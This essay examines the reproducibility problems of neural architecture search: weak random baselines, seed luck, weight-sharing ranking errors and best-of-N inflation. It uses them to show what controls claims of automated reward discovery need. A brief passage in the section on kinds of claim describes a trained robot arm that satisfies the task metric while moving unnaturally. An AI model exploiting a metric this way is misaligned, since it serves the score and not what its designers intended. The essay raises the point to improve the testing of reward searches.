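# What neural architecture search's reproducibility problems teach about claims of automated reward discovery

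## Searching for architectures, rewards and training objectives

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the design of a neural network's structure. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on data. Its architecture is the number of layers, the operations they perform and how they connect, which training normally doesn't change. Experts used to choose architectures by hand, through trial and error. In NAS, a program builds many candidate networks, trains them, compares their accuracy and returns the best.

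Methods such as ENAS and DARTS reported impressive results. From 2019, controlled studies traced much of the reported gain to weak baselines (the simpler methods used for comparison), unequal computing budgets, tricks in the final training, search spaces into which experts had already built good designs, and luck. Researchers now run similar searches over reward functions, training objectives and methods for aligning AI systems with human intentions. How much of such a discovery comes from the search, and how much from the conditions around it? Which controls does a study need before anyone should believe that a program has found a better reward or objective, let alone one that captures what people wanted?

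### The three parts of a search

*Neural Architecture Search* (2018), an early survey of the field, sorts methods by search space, search strategy and how they estimate performance. The same three criteria apply to any automated search.

The search space is the set of candidates that a search may return, and people normally design it. In NAS it is often much smaller than "searching for a network" suggests. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) describes the usual arrangement, in which the search designs only a small building block and a preset or learned plan repeats that block to form the full network. One such block, for a language model, has eight nodes, each applying a simple operation from a short menu. People build a great deal of their knowledge into the menu and the plan before the search begins.

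The search strategy determines which candidates to try next. Random search, the simplest strategy, draws candidates at random, evaluates them and keeps the best. Evolutionary strategies alter the candidates that have scored well so far, and other strategies fit a statistical model to past scores or follow a gradient. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) describes a strategy as a way of condensing the history of past evaluations and a rule that turns this condensed history into the next proposal. Random search uses the history only at the end, to pick the best candidate.

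Evaluation gives each candidate a number, the outer metric, by which the search ranks it. The first generation of NAS methods trained every candidate fully, which took thousands of GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor). Later methods turned to proxy evaluation, which reduces computation by, for example, stopping the training early or letting all candidates share one set of weights. Li and Talwalkar point out that the resulting estimates are noisier or less faithful. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of about a thousand papers, notes that the search strategy and the evaluation are inherently coupled in "one-shot" methods, which use weight sharing. This coupling makes it difficult to credit either one separately.

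### Rewards, objectives and seeds

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward for its actions and learns to act in ways that collect more of it. The reward function is the rule that computes the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses the example of a robot arm that should pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. A reward function for this task might add up three terms, for reaching the cube, lifting it and holding it. The designer judges the trained robot by its success rate, the share of test attempts that end in a two-second hold, so eight successes in ten give 0.8. A reward search tries different versions of the three-term sum and ranks them by the success rate of the robots trained with them.

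The reward need not resemble the outer metric. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), which gave an early formal statement of reward search, includes an example. An agent lives in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The outer metric is its fitness, which rises by one for every time step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. An agent whose reward penalises thirst can therefore achieve higher fitness than one rewarded only for eating. The search space contains 3,240 ways to assign numbers to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Other search spaces are larger. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) searches over twelve continuous numbers in a fixed formula, while Eureka and its successors use a language model to write the reward as a computer program.

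A training objective is the loss or update rule by which the model's parameters change. It may use a reward without being one. The agents of Singh and colleagues learn by Q-learning, a standard rule in which the agent keeps an estimate, for every situation and action, of the reward still to come. After each step it revises the estimate:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation)

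Here α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ, slightly below one, makes later reward count for less. Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.99, the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1 and the best next estimate is 4. The new estimate is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 3.96), or about 2.3. A reward search changes the function that produced the reward of 1. An objective search changes the training objective, which is the whole formula, for instance by changing how it weighs old estimates against new experience. Its search space is a set of possible losses or update rules, its strategy can be any of those above, and its evaluation measures how well agents perform after learning with the candidate rule.

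The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run. In the grid world, those choices include the agent's first estimates (between −0.001 and 0.001), the corners that hold food and water, and the occasional random action. Changing only the seed can make an agent that would have eaten often find the water late instead. Li and Talwalkar stress that in NAS, seeds affect results both during the search and when researchers retrain the winning architecture.

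### Two nested loops

Each of these searches consists of one loop inside another. The inner loop is ordinary training, which adjusts a model's weights with the candidate fixed. The outer loop scores the trained model, records the score and proposes the next candidate. For NAS, *Neural Architecture Search for Dense Prediction Tasks in Computer Vision* (2022) frames this as two linked optimisation problems. The inner problem is to fit the weights to training data, and the outer problem is to find the architecture whose fitted weights have the lowest error on separate validation data.

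For rewards, Li and colleagues write the problem in one line:

R* = the reward R that maximises F(A(R))

A is the learning algorithm, which takes a reward and returns a trained agent, and F is the task metric. If R is a learning rule instead of a reward, and A trains with that rule, the same expression describes objective search. No formula gives F(A(R)) directly, so evaluating a reward requires training an agent with it and measuring the agent's performance. In robotics, this can take hours per candidate and hundreds of hours per search. Because training takes so long, many searches train each candidate only once, on a single seed.

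The loops also receive different information. In *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), only the outer loop uses the task metric, and the agent learns from the candidate reward alone. The metric therefore affects behaviour only by determining which rewards the search keeps. If the metric counts two-second holds but not how the arm moves, a reward that produces smooth motion scores no better than one that produces jerky motion with the same number of holds.

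### Three kinds of claim

"Our search discovered a better reward" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may say nothing about the others.

The result claim is that the architecture, reward or training objective found by the search performs well. To support it, researchers retrain from scratch with the winner on several new seeds, test it on data or tasks not used in the search, and compare it with good alternatives given the same training. The claim doesn't depend on how the winner was found, so it can be true even if the winner was a lucky guess.

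The search claim is that the result was found because of the search strategy. Testing this requires comparing strategies on the same search space, with the same evaluation and a matched budget, meaning the same compute, number of evaluations, tuning and prior knowledge. Random search is the natural baseline. If it finds something as good, the result can be attributed to the space or the number of trials. Random sampling, which reports the average of randomly drawn candidates without selecting any, is a further baseline that measures how good the space is. Each search also needs to be repeated, because its outcome varies by chance. Metoyer, who compares one reward from an adaptive search with one from a random search of equal size, warns that a single draw from each method cannot rank the methods.

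The intent claim is that the search result captures what people wanted. A score on the outer metric cannot establish this, because the metric itself may not capture what people wanted. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* separates the benchmark score from two human judgements: whether the robot completed the task, and whether it did so in the way the rater expected (naturalness). An arm that jerks about while holding the cube for two seconds earns full marks for completion but few for naturalness. An intent claim needs such judgements, as well as tests in situations where the metric could favour behaviour people did not want.

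For an image classifier, accuracy on new pictures is close to what users want, so arguments about NAS have mostly concerned result claims and search claims. Designers, however, use rewards to express what an agent should do. It is easy to call a reward "better" because it led to a higher score, and then to take that to mean it better expresses what the designer wants.

### Best-of-N inflation

Even a result claim can fail for a purely statistical reason. Suppose a search tries N candidates that are all equally good, with true quality q, and measures each of them once. Every measurement is q + s × z, where s is the standard deviation of the noise and z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The search keeps the candidate with the highest score. Since q and s are the same for all, that score equals q + s × (the largest of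 N draws), and on average the winner looks better than it is by

s × (expected maximum of N standard normal draws).

The expected maximum is zero for a single candidate. For two it is positive, because the larger of two draws tends to lie above the mean. For N candidates it is N × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx, where φ(x) is the density of one draw at x, Φ(x)^(N−1) is the probability that all the others fall below x, and the factor N accounts for the fact that any candidate may be the highest. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the values, some of which appear below with the inflation they imply for noise of 10 points.

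| Equally good candidates | Expected maximum | Inflation if s = 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 17.7 |
| 80 | 2.43 | 24.3 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 27.5 |

If 80 candidate rewards all yield agents that truly succeed half the time, and the measurements have noise of 10 points, the best of them will show a success rate of about 74%. Each measurement is unbiased by itself, but choosing a reward by its score and then reporting the same score introduces bias. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse, and it does not require the noise to be normally distributed. *Valuing Winners* (2026) gives the general argument: the maximum is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality the expected value of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest true value.

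The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates and in direct proportion to the noise. Going from 10 candidates to 80 adds about 9 points in the example. Training each of the 80 on four seeds and averaging the results would halve the noise, and so halve the inflation to about 12 points, but it would take four times as much compute.

Retesting takes less compute. If the winner is trained again on a fresh seed, its new score is q + s × z′, where z′ is a new draw that played no part in the selection. The average of z′ is zero, so the expected score falls back to 50%. A single retest is still noisy, but averaging over m fresh seeds reduces the standard error to s/√m, which is about 4.5 points for five seeds and 2.2 for twenty. If the retest scores are also used to choose a winner, they are subject to the same selection bias, so the final comparison needs new seeds. In Metoyer's design,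 three finalists from each search are retested on fresh seeds, the best retest score determines the winner, and a third set of seeds is used for the final comparison. The retest should also replace anything else the search used repeatedly. For example, if every candidate answered the same 16 test questions, the winner may have fit those questions by luck, so the retest needs new questions as well as new seeds.

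Real candidates usually differ in true quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) calculates that part for the case where true quality, like the noise, is normally distributed. The genuine share of the lead is the variance of true quality divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. Errors that affect all candidates equally are left out because they don't change the ranking. If the true quality of the 80 rewards has a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the noise, the winner appears about 34 points better than the average candidate but is really only about 17 points better.

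The same problem affects comparisons between searches. If all candidates are equally good, the best of 80 will still appear to beat the best of 10 by about 9 points, and a single hand-written reward trained once by about 24. Retesting each search's winner and the hand-written reward on new seeds removes this false advantage, but the comparison is still unfair. When candidates do differ in quality, a search with 80 tries has more chances to find a very good one, and a random search with 80 tries would have had those chances too.

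## Random search matched to the budget of ENAS and DARTS

Researchers took up NAS widely after Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, reported networks that rivalled the best human designs on two standard benchmarks. Their search strategy is a neural network, the controller, which designs an architecture one choice at a time. It chooses the height and width of a layer's filters, the number of filters, and the earlier layers that feed into it. A program builds the resulting network and trains it for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The network's accuracy on validation images is the controller's reward, and reinforcement learning makes the controller more likely to repeat choices that led to accurate networks. The controller tried 12,800 architectures, with 800 graphics processors (GPUs) training 800 networks at a time. Zoph and Le report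 that the search took three to four weeks, which comes to between 17,000 and 22,000 GPU-days.

CIFAR-10 contains small images in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A network's score is the percentage of test images it misclassifies. Penn Treebank is a small collection of English text on which a language model predicts each next word. The model's score is its perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 60 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. Lower scores are better on both benchmarks.

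On Penn Treebank, Zoph and Le reached a perplexity of 62.4, 3.6 points better than the previous best. On CIFAR-10, their best search gave an error of 4.47%, and adding 40 filters to every layer lowered it to 3.65%, just under the 3.74% of a comparable human design. They also tuned the winning architecture's learning rate and other training settings after the search. Adding filters or tuning the settings might also have helped a randomly chosen architecture.

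Zoph and Le tested their controller against random search on Penn Treebank. After every 400 models, they compared the best models each strategy had found so far, and the controller's were better each time. They showed the result only as a plot of the differences, but both strategies had tried the same number of candidates. The later methods that needed less compute came with much weaker comparisons to random search.

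### How weight sharing cut the cost

Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, observed that Zoph and Le's method trained thousands of networks, used only one number from each, and discarded the weights. ENAS keeps their controller but shares one set of weights among all candidates. In its language-model search space, a candidate has 12 nodes, and each node takes its input from an earlier node and applies one of four simple functions. Every possible connection has its own block of weights. If two candidates both connect node 2 to node 5, they use the same block, so one set of blocks serves about 10^15 candidates.

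ENAS alternates between two phases. In the first, it makes one pass through the training data and adjusts the blocks of the architectures the controller samples. In the second, it holds the blocks fixed and trains the controller, using each sampled architecture's score on a small batch of validation data as the reward. At the end, it samples several architectures, picks the one that scores highest on a single batch, and trains it from scratch. A search took less than 16 hours on one graphics processor, which reduced GPU-hours more than a thousandfold.

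With weight sharing, a candidate's score depends on weights that other candidates helped train. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that the procedure is not guaranteed to converge and that sharing keeps any single architecture from reaching its best performance. Whether the scores still rank candidates correctly became a separate research question.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller as well. During a DARTS search, every connection carries all the candidate operations at once, and the network mixes their outputs in adjustable proportions:

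share of operation o = exp(α_o) / (sum of exp(α) over all candidate operations)

With three operations and α values of 1, 0 and 0, the shares are about 58%, 21% and 21%. Because the shares change smoothly with α, gradient descent can improve them. The search alternates between changing α to lower the loss on validation data and changing the network's weights to lower the loss on training data. The "second-order" version, which gave the better results, computes the α step as if the weights had already moved one training step further. At the end, DARTS keeps only the operations with the largest shares.

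Liu and colleagues ran this search four times with different seeds, briefly trained the four resulting architectures, and kept the one that did best on validation data. After full training, it reached a perplexity of 55.7 on Penn Treebank and an average error of 2.76% over ten runs on CIFAR-10. Search and selection together took 2 GPU-days for language and 5 for images.

### One random architecture, then eight, then 24

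To test whether ENAS's results came from the controller or the search space, Pham and colleagues trained one random architecture from each of their search spaces with the same settings as the ENAS winner. The random language model had a perplexity of 81.2, against 55.8 for ENAS. The random image network built from repeated cells (small building blocks) had an error of 6.77%, against 3.54% for ENAS.

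In the terms used earlier, this is random sampling with a sample of one. ENAS chose its architecture from many candidates and the baseline involved no choice, so the gap would look large even if the controller only supplied candidates to choose from. One draw is also weak evidence about the search space, since it may be unusually bad.

Liu and colleagues did better, drawing 24 random architectures for images and 8 for language, training each briefly, and keeping the best by validation score. The selected architectures reached an error of 3.29% on images and a perplexity of 59.4 on language. They called random search competitive and took this as a sign of how much search space design matters, but still reported that DARTS improved on it significantly.

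The random search used about as much GPU time as DARTS. It tested few architectures because each one needed its own training run, about four GPU-hours for images, whereas DARTS evaluated its candidates through shared weights. The comparison therefore changed both the search strategy and the evaluation method, and either could have caused the gap of half a percentage point on images.

The language results also depended heavily on how the final network was trained. Liu and colleagues got a perplexity of 63.1 when they ran ENAS's released code and 58.6 when they trained the ENAS architecture in their own setup. This 4.5-point difference is larger than the 3.7-point difference between DARTS and its random baseline.

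### Giving random search a cheap evaluation

Li and Talwalkar treated NAS as a case of hyperparameter optimisation, the older problem of choosing settings that training does not adjust. Random search is hard to beat on that problem, particularly when it stops unpromising candidates early. They combined random sampling with two less compute-intensive ways of evaluating candidates.

The first is ASHA, an early-stopping method from *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018). It builds on successive halving, which eliminates the weaker candidates in rounds. For example, nine random candidates each train for one unit of time, the best three then train for three units, and the best of those trains for nine. Each round takes nine units in total, so all three take 27, whereas training all nine candidates for nine units would take 81. In this basic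 form, processors sit idle until the slowest candidate in a round has finished. ASHA avoids the wait by having each free processor continue with a candidate in the top third of those that have finished the round so far, or start a new random candidate if there is none. With n candidates in the first round, roughly √n of these early promotions turn out to be mistakes. Li and Talwalkar started every architecture with one epoch and promoted the top quarter each time to four times as much training, up to 300 epochs.

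ASHA got through more than 300 language architectures in 2 GPU-days and more than 700 image architectures in 9.

The second baseline is random search with weight sharing. For each small batch of training data, the program draws an architecture at random and updates only the shared weights that architecture uses. It then uses the trained weights to score thousands of new random architectures (2,000 per search for language and 5,000 for images, in the final settings) and keeps the best. This is close to ENAS without the controller. Li and Talwalkar ran the search four times, as Liu and colleagues had done with DARTS, retrained the four winners from scratch, and gave the best of them a full evaluation.

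They used the DARTS search spaces and largely the same final training, and also reran DARTS. The CIFAR-10 errors below are averages over several training seeds, except for ENAS, which has a single figure.

| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error (%) | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search by Liu and colleagues (8 and 24 architectures) | 59.4 | 2 | 3.29 | 4 |
| ENAS, published | 56.3 | 0.5 (one search) | 2.89 | 0.5 (one search) |
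| DARTS, published | 55.7 | 2 | 2.76 | 5 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2 | 2.78 | 10 |
| ASHA | 56.4 | 2 | 3.03 | 9 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 1.25 | 2.85 | 9.7 |

Li and Talwalkar quote a perplexity of 56.3 for ENAS, though one version of the ENAS paper gives 55.8. They could not reproduce 56.3 with the architecture and code that Pham and colleagues released.

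On Penn Treebank, ASHA closed 3.0 of the 3.7 points between DARTS and the earlier random baseline, with the same 2 GPU-days. It still drew its candidates at random, but it stopped training bad ones early and so could try about forty times as many. Random search with weight sharing finished slightly ahead of DARTS.

That narrow lead disappeared when Li and Talwalkar repeated the whole random search with new seeds and got a perplexity of 56.5 instead of 55.5. This one-point difference between two runs of the same method is larger than the difference between DARTS and ASHA, so one or two runs of each method were not enough to rank them on this benchmark. The architectures selected in the two searches had almost identical validation perplexities, 63.8 and 63.9, when they were chosen after 300 epochs. They differed noticeably only after the final training of 3,600 epochs.

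The ranking is clearer on CIFAR-10. Six independent runs of random search with weight sharing gave errors of 2.85%, 2.86%, 2.88%, 2.95%, 2.98% and 3.00%, a mean of 2.92%. All six beat ASHA's 3.03%. The two DARTS searches gave 2.76% and 2.78%, on average about 0.15 percentage points lower than random search, or 15 of the 10,000 test images. Both were well below all six random runs, so DARTS probably has a small advantage here, although two searches are a small sample.

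Li and Talwalkar also state that ASHA performs at least as well as ENAS on both benchmarks. On the image benchmark, this claim relies on ASHA's best training seed, which had an error of 2.85%, compared with a single figure of 2.89% for ENAS. ASHA's ten seeds averaged 3.03% with a standard deviation of 0.13. The best of ten seeds should beat the average by about 1.54 standard deviations through luck alone, which would give an error of about 2.83%. It isn't known how many training runs lie behind ENAS's figure, so the comparison is weak evidence for or against the claim.

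### Exact and broad reproducibility

Li and Talwalkar distinguish two kinds of reproducibility. Exact reproducibility means that others can obtain the reported number again, and broad reproducibility means that the result is robust, for instance that different seeds give a similar number. Their own language result is exactly reproducible but largely lacks broad reproducibility. Anyone with the right seeds and hardware can get 55.5 again without learning that other seeds give 56.5.

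They checked 12 papers that had introduced new NAS methods at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR since 2018, looking for four items:

- the code for the search;
- the code for training and testing the final architecture;
- the random seeds for both stages;
- documentation of any tuning of the final architecture's training settings.

Exact reproducibility requires all four, and none of the 12 papers supplied them all. Six released the search code and seven the evaluation code, but none of the seven supplied seeds. The papers on ENAS and DARTS released both kinds of code but did not document their final tuning. Broad reproducibility can be checked without the original seeds, but it requires repeated searches. Ten of the 12 papers reported only the best architecture they had found, presumably from a single search. Li and Talwalkar praise DARTS in particular because Liu and colleagues acknowledged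 that results vary with the seed and ran the search several times.

Even with all four items, exact repetition can fail for mundane reasons. According to the instructions for *randomNAS_release*, the code that Li and Talwalkar published, the image results repeat exactly only on one model of graphics processor and the language results only on another. Their ASHA runs are not exactly reproducible because ASHA's decisions depend on the order in which processors happen to finish.

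Li and Talwalkar also proposed a better way to report the value of a search strategy. The "multiple of random search" is the compute random search needs to match a method's result, divided by the compute the method used. If a method takes 2 GPU-days and random search needs 10 to do equally well, the multiple is 5. This measures the benefit in compute and does not reward a method for beating a baseline that was given too little time. They did not calculate it for DARTS. In their results, random search with weight sharing matched DARTS on Penn Treebank with less compute in one run but failed to match it in the other, and it never matched DARTS on CIFAR-10. A reliable multiple would need many more runs.

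### Weak points of the study, and what survives

A matched budget includes tuning, and Li and Talwalkar tuned their random search with weight sharing until it matched or nearly matched DARTS. On CIFAR-10 they tried five settings in turn, changing the length of training, the number of architectures scored and the size of the network used in the search. With the original DARTS settings, the architectures selected by four random searches had an average error of 3.45% after retraining, compared with 2.94% for DARTS. The final settings reduced random search's error to 3.03%, closing about four fifths of the gap. The GPU-days in the table don't include these trials. Nobody knows how much tuning went into the DARTS settings either, and Li and Talwalkar trained their final networks with settings that Liu and colleagues had chosen for the DARTS winner.

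The language result depends much less on tuning. Random search with the original DARTS settings already averaged 65.9 at the selection stage, compared with 66.0 for the DARTS rerun and 65.1 for the published DARTS searches. The objection doesn't apply to ASHA on either benchmark, because ASHA used its default settings throughout.

Li and Talwalkar's use of test data is a more serious problem. In their main text, they describe scoring the sampled CIFAR-10 architectures on the test set. In their appendix, they describe using the validation set instead, so this may be a slip of wording, although the published version repeats it. A slip is less likely to explain the next stage, where they report test errors for the retrained winners and use these to pick the architecture for the final evaluation. Training that architecture on ten fresh seeds removes the luck of the seed, but not a lucky fit to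 those test images. Liu and colleagues never used the test set for selection. The DARTS rerun shared part of the problem, since Li and Talwalkar chose among its four results in the same way, but unlike random search it did not go through five rounds of adjustment. The winning random architecture also had 4.3 million weights, compared with 3.3 million for DARTS. All of this favours random search, so the true lead of DARTS on images may be somewhat larger than 0.15 points.

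The rerun also exposed a weakness in how Liu and colleagues chose their final DARTS architecture. For images, they chose after training the candidates for 100 epochs. Of Li and Talwalkar's four DARTS architectures, the one that ranked first after 100 epochs came last after 600, and the one that ranked third came first. Li and Talwalkar therefore trained all four for 600 epochs before choosing, so their selection took 6 GPU-days instead of 1.

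Even with these faults, the original comparisons were inadequate. Sampling one, 8 or 24 random architectures greatly understated what random search could do, as ASHA showed without special tuning. The claim about DARTS's results held up well, since an independent search produced an architecture almost as good as the published one. The claim about its search method held up less well, with a small advantage over random search on images and no clear advantage on language. The evidence that ENAS's controller mattered had come mainly from comparisons with single random architectures, and a search without a controller did about as well.

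In the study's image experiments, random search did better with shared weights than with early stopping in all six runs, with similar compute, so ENAS's weight sharing was a useful way to evaluate architectures even if its search strategy added little. Search strategy can still matter on other problems, since the near-tie was on only two small benchmarks. *Can Weight Sharing Outperform Random Architecture Search?* compared efficient search methods with random search on progressively larger and harder search spaces for image classification and object detection. The results varied by problem, but the efficient methods did substantially better than random search on some large, realistic tasks.

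## Searched architectures against average ones

Li and Talwalkar compared NAS methods with random search. Two studies presented at ICLR in 2020 used a baseline that is easier to beat, random sampling without selection. A search strategy that works at all should beat the average architecture in its own search space, so failing this test is more informative than passing it.

### Ten searches against ten random draws

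In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) tested ENAS, DARTS and NAO. NAO trains a network to represent each architecture as a point in a continuous space and to predict its performance from that point. It then moves towards points with better predicted performance and converts them back into architectures.

They ran each method ten times with different seeds and drew ten random architectures as the baseline. They then trained all of these architectures from scratch in the same way, for 1,000 epochs on language and 600 on images. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the ten runs. Accuracy is 100% minus the error. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the method were no different from random sampling.

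| Measure | Random sampling | ENAS | DARTS | NAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank perplexity | 60.13 ± 0.65 | 59.88 ± 1.92 | 60.61 ± 2.54 | 61.99 ± 1.95 |
| p-value, perplexity | – | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | 96.44 ± 0.19 | 96.79 ± 0.11 | 96.62 ± 0.23 | 96.86 ± 0.17 |
| p-value, accuracy | – | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

On language, ENAS and DARTS were indistinguishable from random sampling, and NAO was reliably worse. The best of these architectures, with a perplexity of 57.60, was one of the ten random draws.

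Yu and colleagues write that none of the methods significantly outperforms random sampling, yet by their own tests ENAS and NAO do so on the image task. The two methods' leads are small in absolute terms, at 0.35 and 0.42 percentage points, or 35 and 42 of the 10,000 test images. The difference is larger in relative terms. Random architectures misclassify 3.56% of the images and NAO's misclassify 3.14%, so NAO's make 12% fewer errors.

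Repeated searches also produced worse results, on average, than the published ones. For language, seed 1267, which Liu and colleagues had released for DARTS, reproduced the published perplexity of 55.7, but the next ten seeds, used by Yu and colleagues, averaged 60.61. Shorter training probably explains part of that gap, since the best random architecture improved from 57.60 to 55.93 when Yu and colleagues trained it for 4,000 epochs. For images, the published DARTS architecture reached 97.15% accuracy when they retrained it, while the best of their own ten DARTS searches reached 96.80%. The pattern was stronger for BayesNAS, a fourth method tested only on images. Its published architecture reached 97.13% on retraining, but ten new searches averaged 95.99%, below random sampling. In both cases, retraining supports the claim about the published architecture, but the new searches don't support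 the claim about the search method, because it seldom finds anything as good.

### Search spaces small enough to check

A tie with random sampling could mean that the searches fail, or that the space contains nothing much better than average. To find out which, Yu and colleagues used spaces where they knew how good every architecture was. They cut the language cell from 12 nodes to 2, which leaves 2! × 4² = 32 possible architectures, and trained each one ten times, using about 5,000 GPU-hours.

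The best of the 32 architectures had a validation perplexity of 65.38 and the average was 69.69, so a search could have improved on the average. None of the methods found the best architecture. ENAS returned the same one in all ten runs, and its perplexity of 69.99 was slightly worse than average. DARTS averaged 71.29 and never returned one of the top five, while NAO did better than average at 68.66.

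For images they used NASBench-101, a table of the measured accuracies of 423,624 small networks. The best network in it reaches 95.06%. The best that NAO found in ten runs reached 93.33% and ranked about 19,500th, which puts it in the top 5%. That sounds respectable until one asks what ten random draws would have found. The probability that all ten rank below position r in a list of N is

(1 − r/N)^10

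which is 0.62 for NAO, 0.24 for DARTS and 0.07 for ENAS. (The formula printed in the study's appendix gives the complement, but its tabulated values follow this one.) The best of ten random draws would therefore beat the best of ten ENAS searches 93 times in 100.

### How shared weights reorder the candidates

Yu and colleagues traced much of this failure to the proxy evaluation. All the methods they tested score candidates with shared weights, and if those scores rank the candidates wrongly, the search will learn to prefer the wrong architectures, however good its strategy.

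They measured the problem with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same items. It counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose four architectures truly rank A, B, C, D and a proxy evaluation ranks them B, A, D, C. The proxy reverses two of the six pairs (A with B, and C with D) and gets four right, so τ = (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, which is two thirds in this example.

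To test weight sharing apart from any search strategy, they trained the shared weights on randomly drawn architectures, as Li and Talwalkar had done. They then compared how the architectures ranked with shared weights and with independent training. For the 32 language architectures, tau averaged −0.004 over ten runs, which is no better than chance, and single runs ranged from −0.116 to 0.282. For the image networks, on samples of up to 200, tau averaged 0.195, which means about 60% of pairs were in the right order. Agreement was better in smaller image spaces, with a tau of 0.441 for cells of four nodes against 0.195 for seven. This is consistent with the idea that candidates interfere more when more of them share the same weights.

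The study's next experiment is its most useful because it changes the evaluation but keeps the search strategy. Yu and colleagues let ENAS and NAO learn from the accuracies stored in NASBench-101 instead of shared-weight scores. ENAS's average result rose from 91.83% to 93.54%, and NAO's from 92.59% to 93.08%. The chance that the best of ten searches beats ten random draws rose from 0.07 to 0.90 for ENAS and from 0.62 to 0.92 for NAO. ENAS's controller can evidently learn something when its reward is accurate.

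This is still not enough to support a claim about the search. Each run now looks up the true accuracy of many architectures, so a fair comparison would allow a random search as many look-ups. NAO's best network ranked 3,543rd, and by the formula above, about 83 random draws, or only eight or nine look-ups per run, have an even chance of including a better one.

Adam and Lorraine, in *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques*, examined the ENAS controller. Scored with shared weights, language-model architectures from a trained controller had an average perplexity of 90.58, against 272.94 for those from an untrained one. This comparison cannot show that the trained controller's architectures are better, because a trained controller draws from a narrow set of architectures, and the weights they use get more training. That extra training alone improves their scores, and the better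 scores make the controller draw those architectures even more often.

Adam and Lorraine also recorded the controller's hidden state, the list of numbers that should keep track of its choices so far. The hidden state ended at the same values after each of 100 different architectures. The controller was choosing each part independently of the others, so it couldn't have learned which parts work well together. Adam and Lorraine then added a penalty that forced it to keep track of its choices, but they did not test whether it found better architectures as a result. Yu and colleagues had interpreted the fact that ENAS kept returning the same language architecture as robustness to the seed, but a self-reinforcing preference would produce the same result.

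### Evidence that shared weights can rank

Bender, Kindermans and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Simplifying One-Shot Architecture Search*, had reported nearly the opposite. They trained one large network containing all the candidate operations, randomly switching off parts of it during training so that it would learn to work without them. They then scored about 20,000 random architectures by switching off the operations each one lacked. To check the scores, they grouped the architectures by score and trained four per group from scratch. Architectures with higher scores almost always did better.

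Yu and colleagues reply that ENAS, DARTS and NAO train their shared weights differently, and that Bender's team estimated the relationship from a small sample, whereas Yu's team had checked complete spaces. The second point is only partly true, since Yu's team also sampled on NASBench-101. Pourchot, Ducarouge and Sigaud (2020), in *To Share or Not To Share*, make a sharper objection to the sample. Taking equal numbers from every score group gives very bad architectures far more weight than they have in the search space, and bad architectures are easy to tell from good ones. The figures from Bender's team support this. Scores with shared weights ran from 30% to 90%, but architectures scoring between 80% and 85% averaged 94.1% after short independent training, and those scoring 90% or more averaged 94.4%. The independent training also lasted only about 28 epochs, a tenth of the full length.

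The method of Bender and colleagues nonetheless led to better architectures than random sampling did. Ten top-ranked architectures beat ten random ones by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, depending on network size. The top-ranked ones had about 1.6 times as many weights, which might have explained their lead. The researchers therefore also picked the smallest architectures that scored above a threshold. At one typical network size, these reached 96.0% accuracy with 5.0 million weights, compared with 95.6% and 6.7 million for random ones.

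*Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) helps to explain how careful studies could disagree so much. In a space of 64 image architectures, each trained independently ten times, shared-weight rankings had an average tau of 0.46 to 0.51 with the true ranking. In a single run, however, tau moved between 0.1 and 0.7 over the last ten epochs, so a study's result could depend on when training stopped. The rankings were good at identifying poor architectures but could hardly separate the good ones. The architecture ranked first by the shared weights was, on average, between 15th and 19th in the true ranking. Such rankings would show a strong trend across the wide range that Bender's team sampled but would be a poor way to choose the best architecture.

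A tau of 1 is also too high a standard. When Zhang and colleagues trained all 64 architectures independently and repeated this with new seeds, the rankings agreed with one another at a tau of only 0.71. Tau falls further when many candidates are almost tied, although mixing up near-equals does a search little harm. For this reason Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann (2021), in *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS*, count architectures within 0.1 points of each other as tied. They found that training the shared weights better improved the ranking, and that simple random search then matched more complicated strategies.

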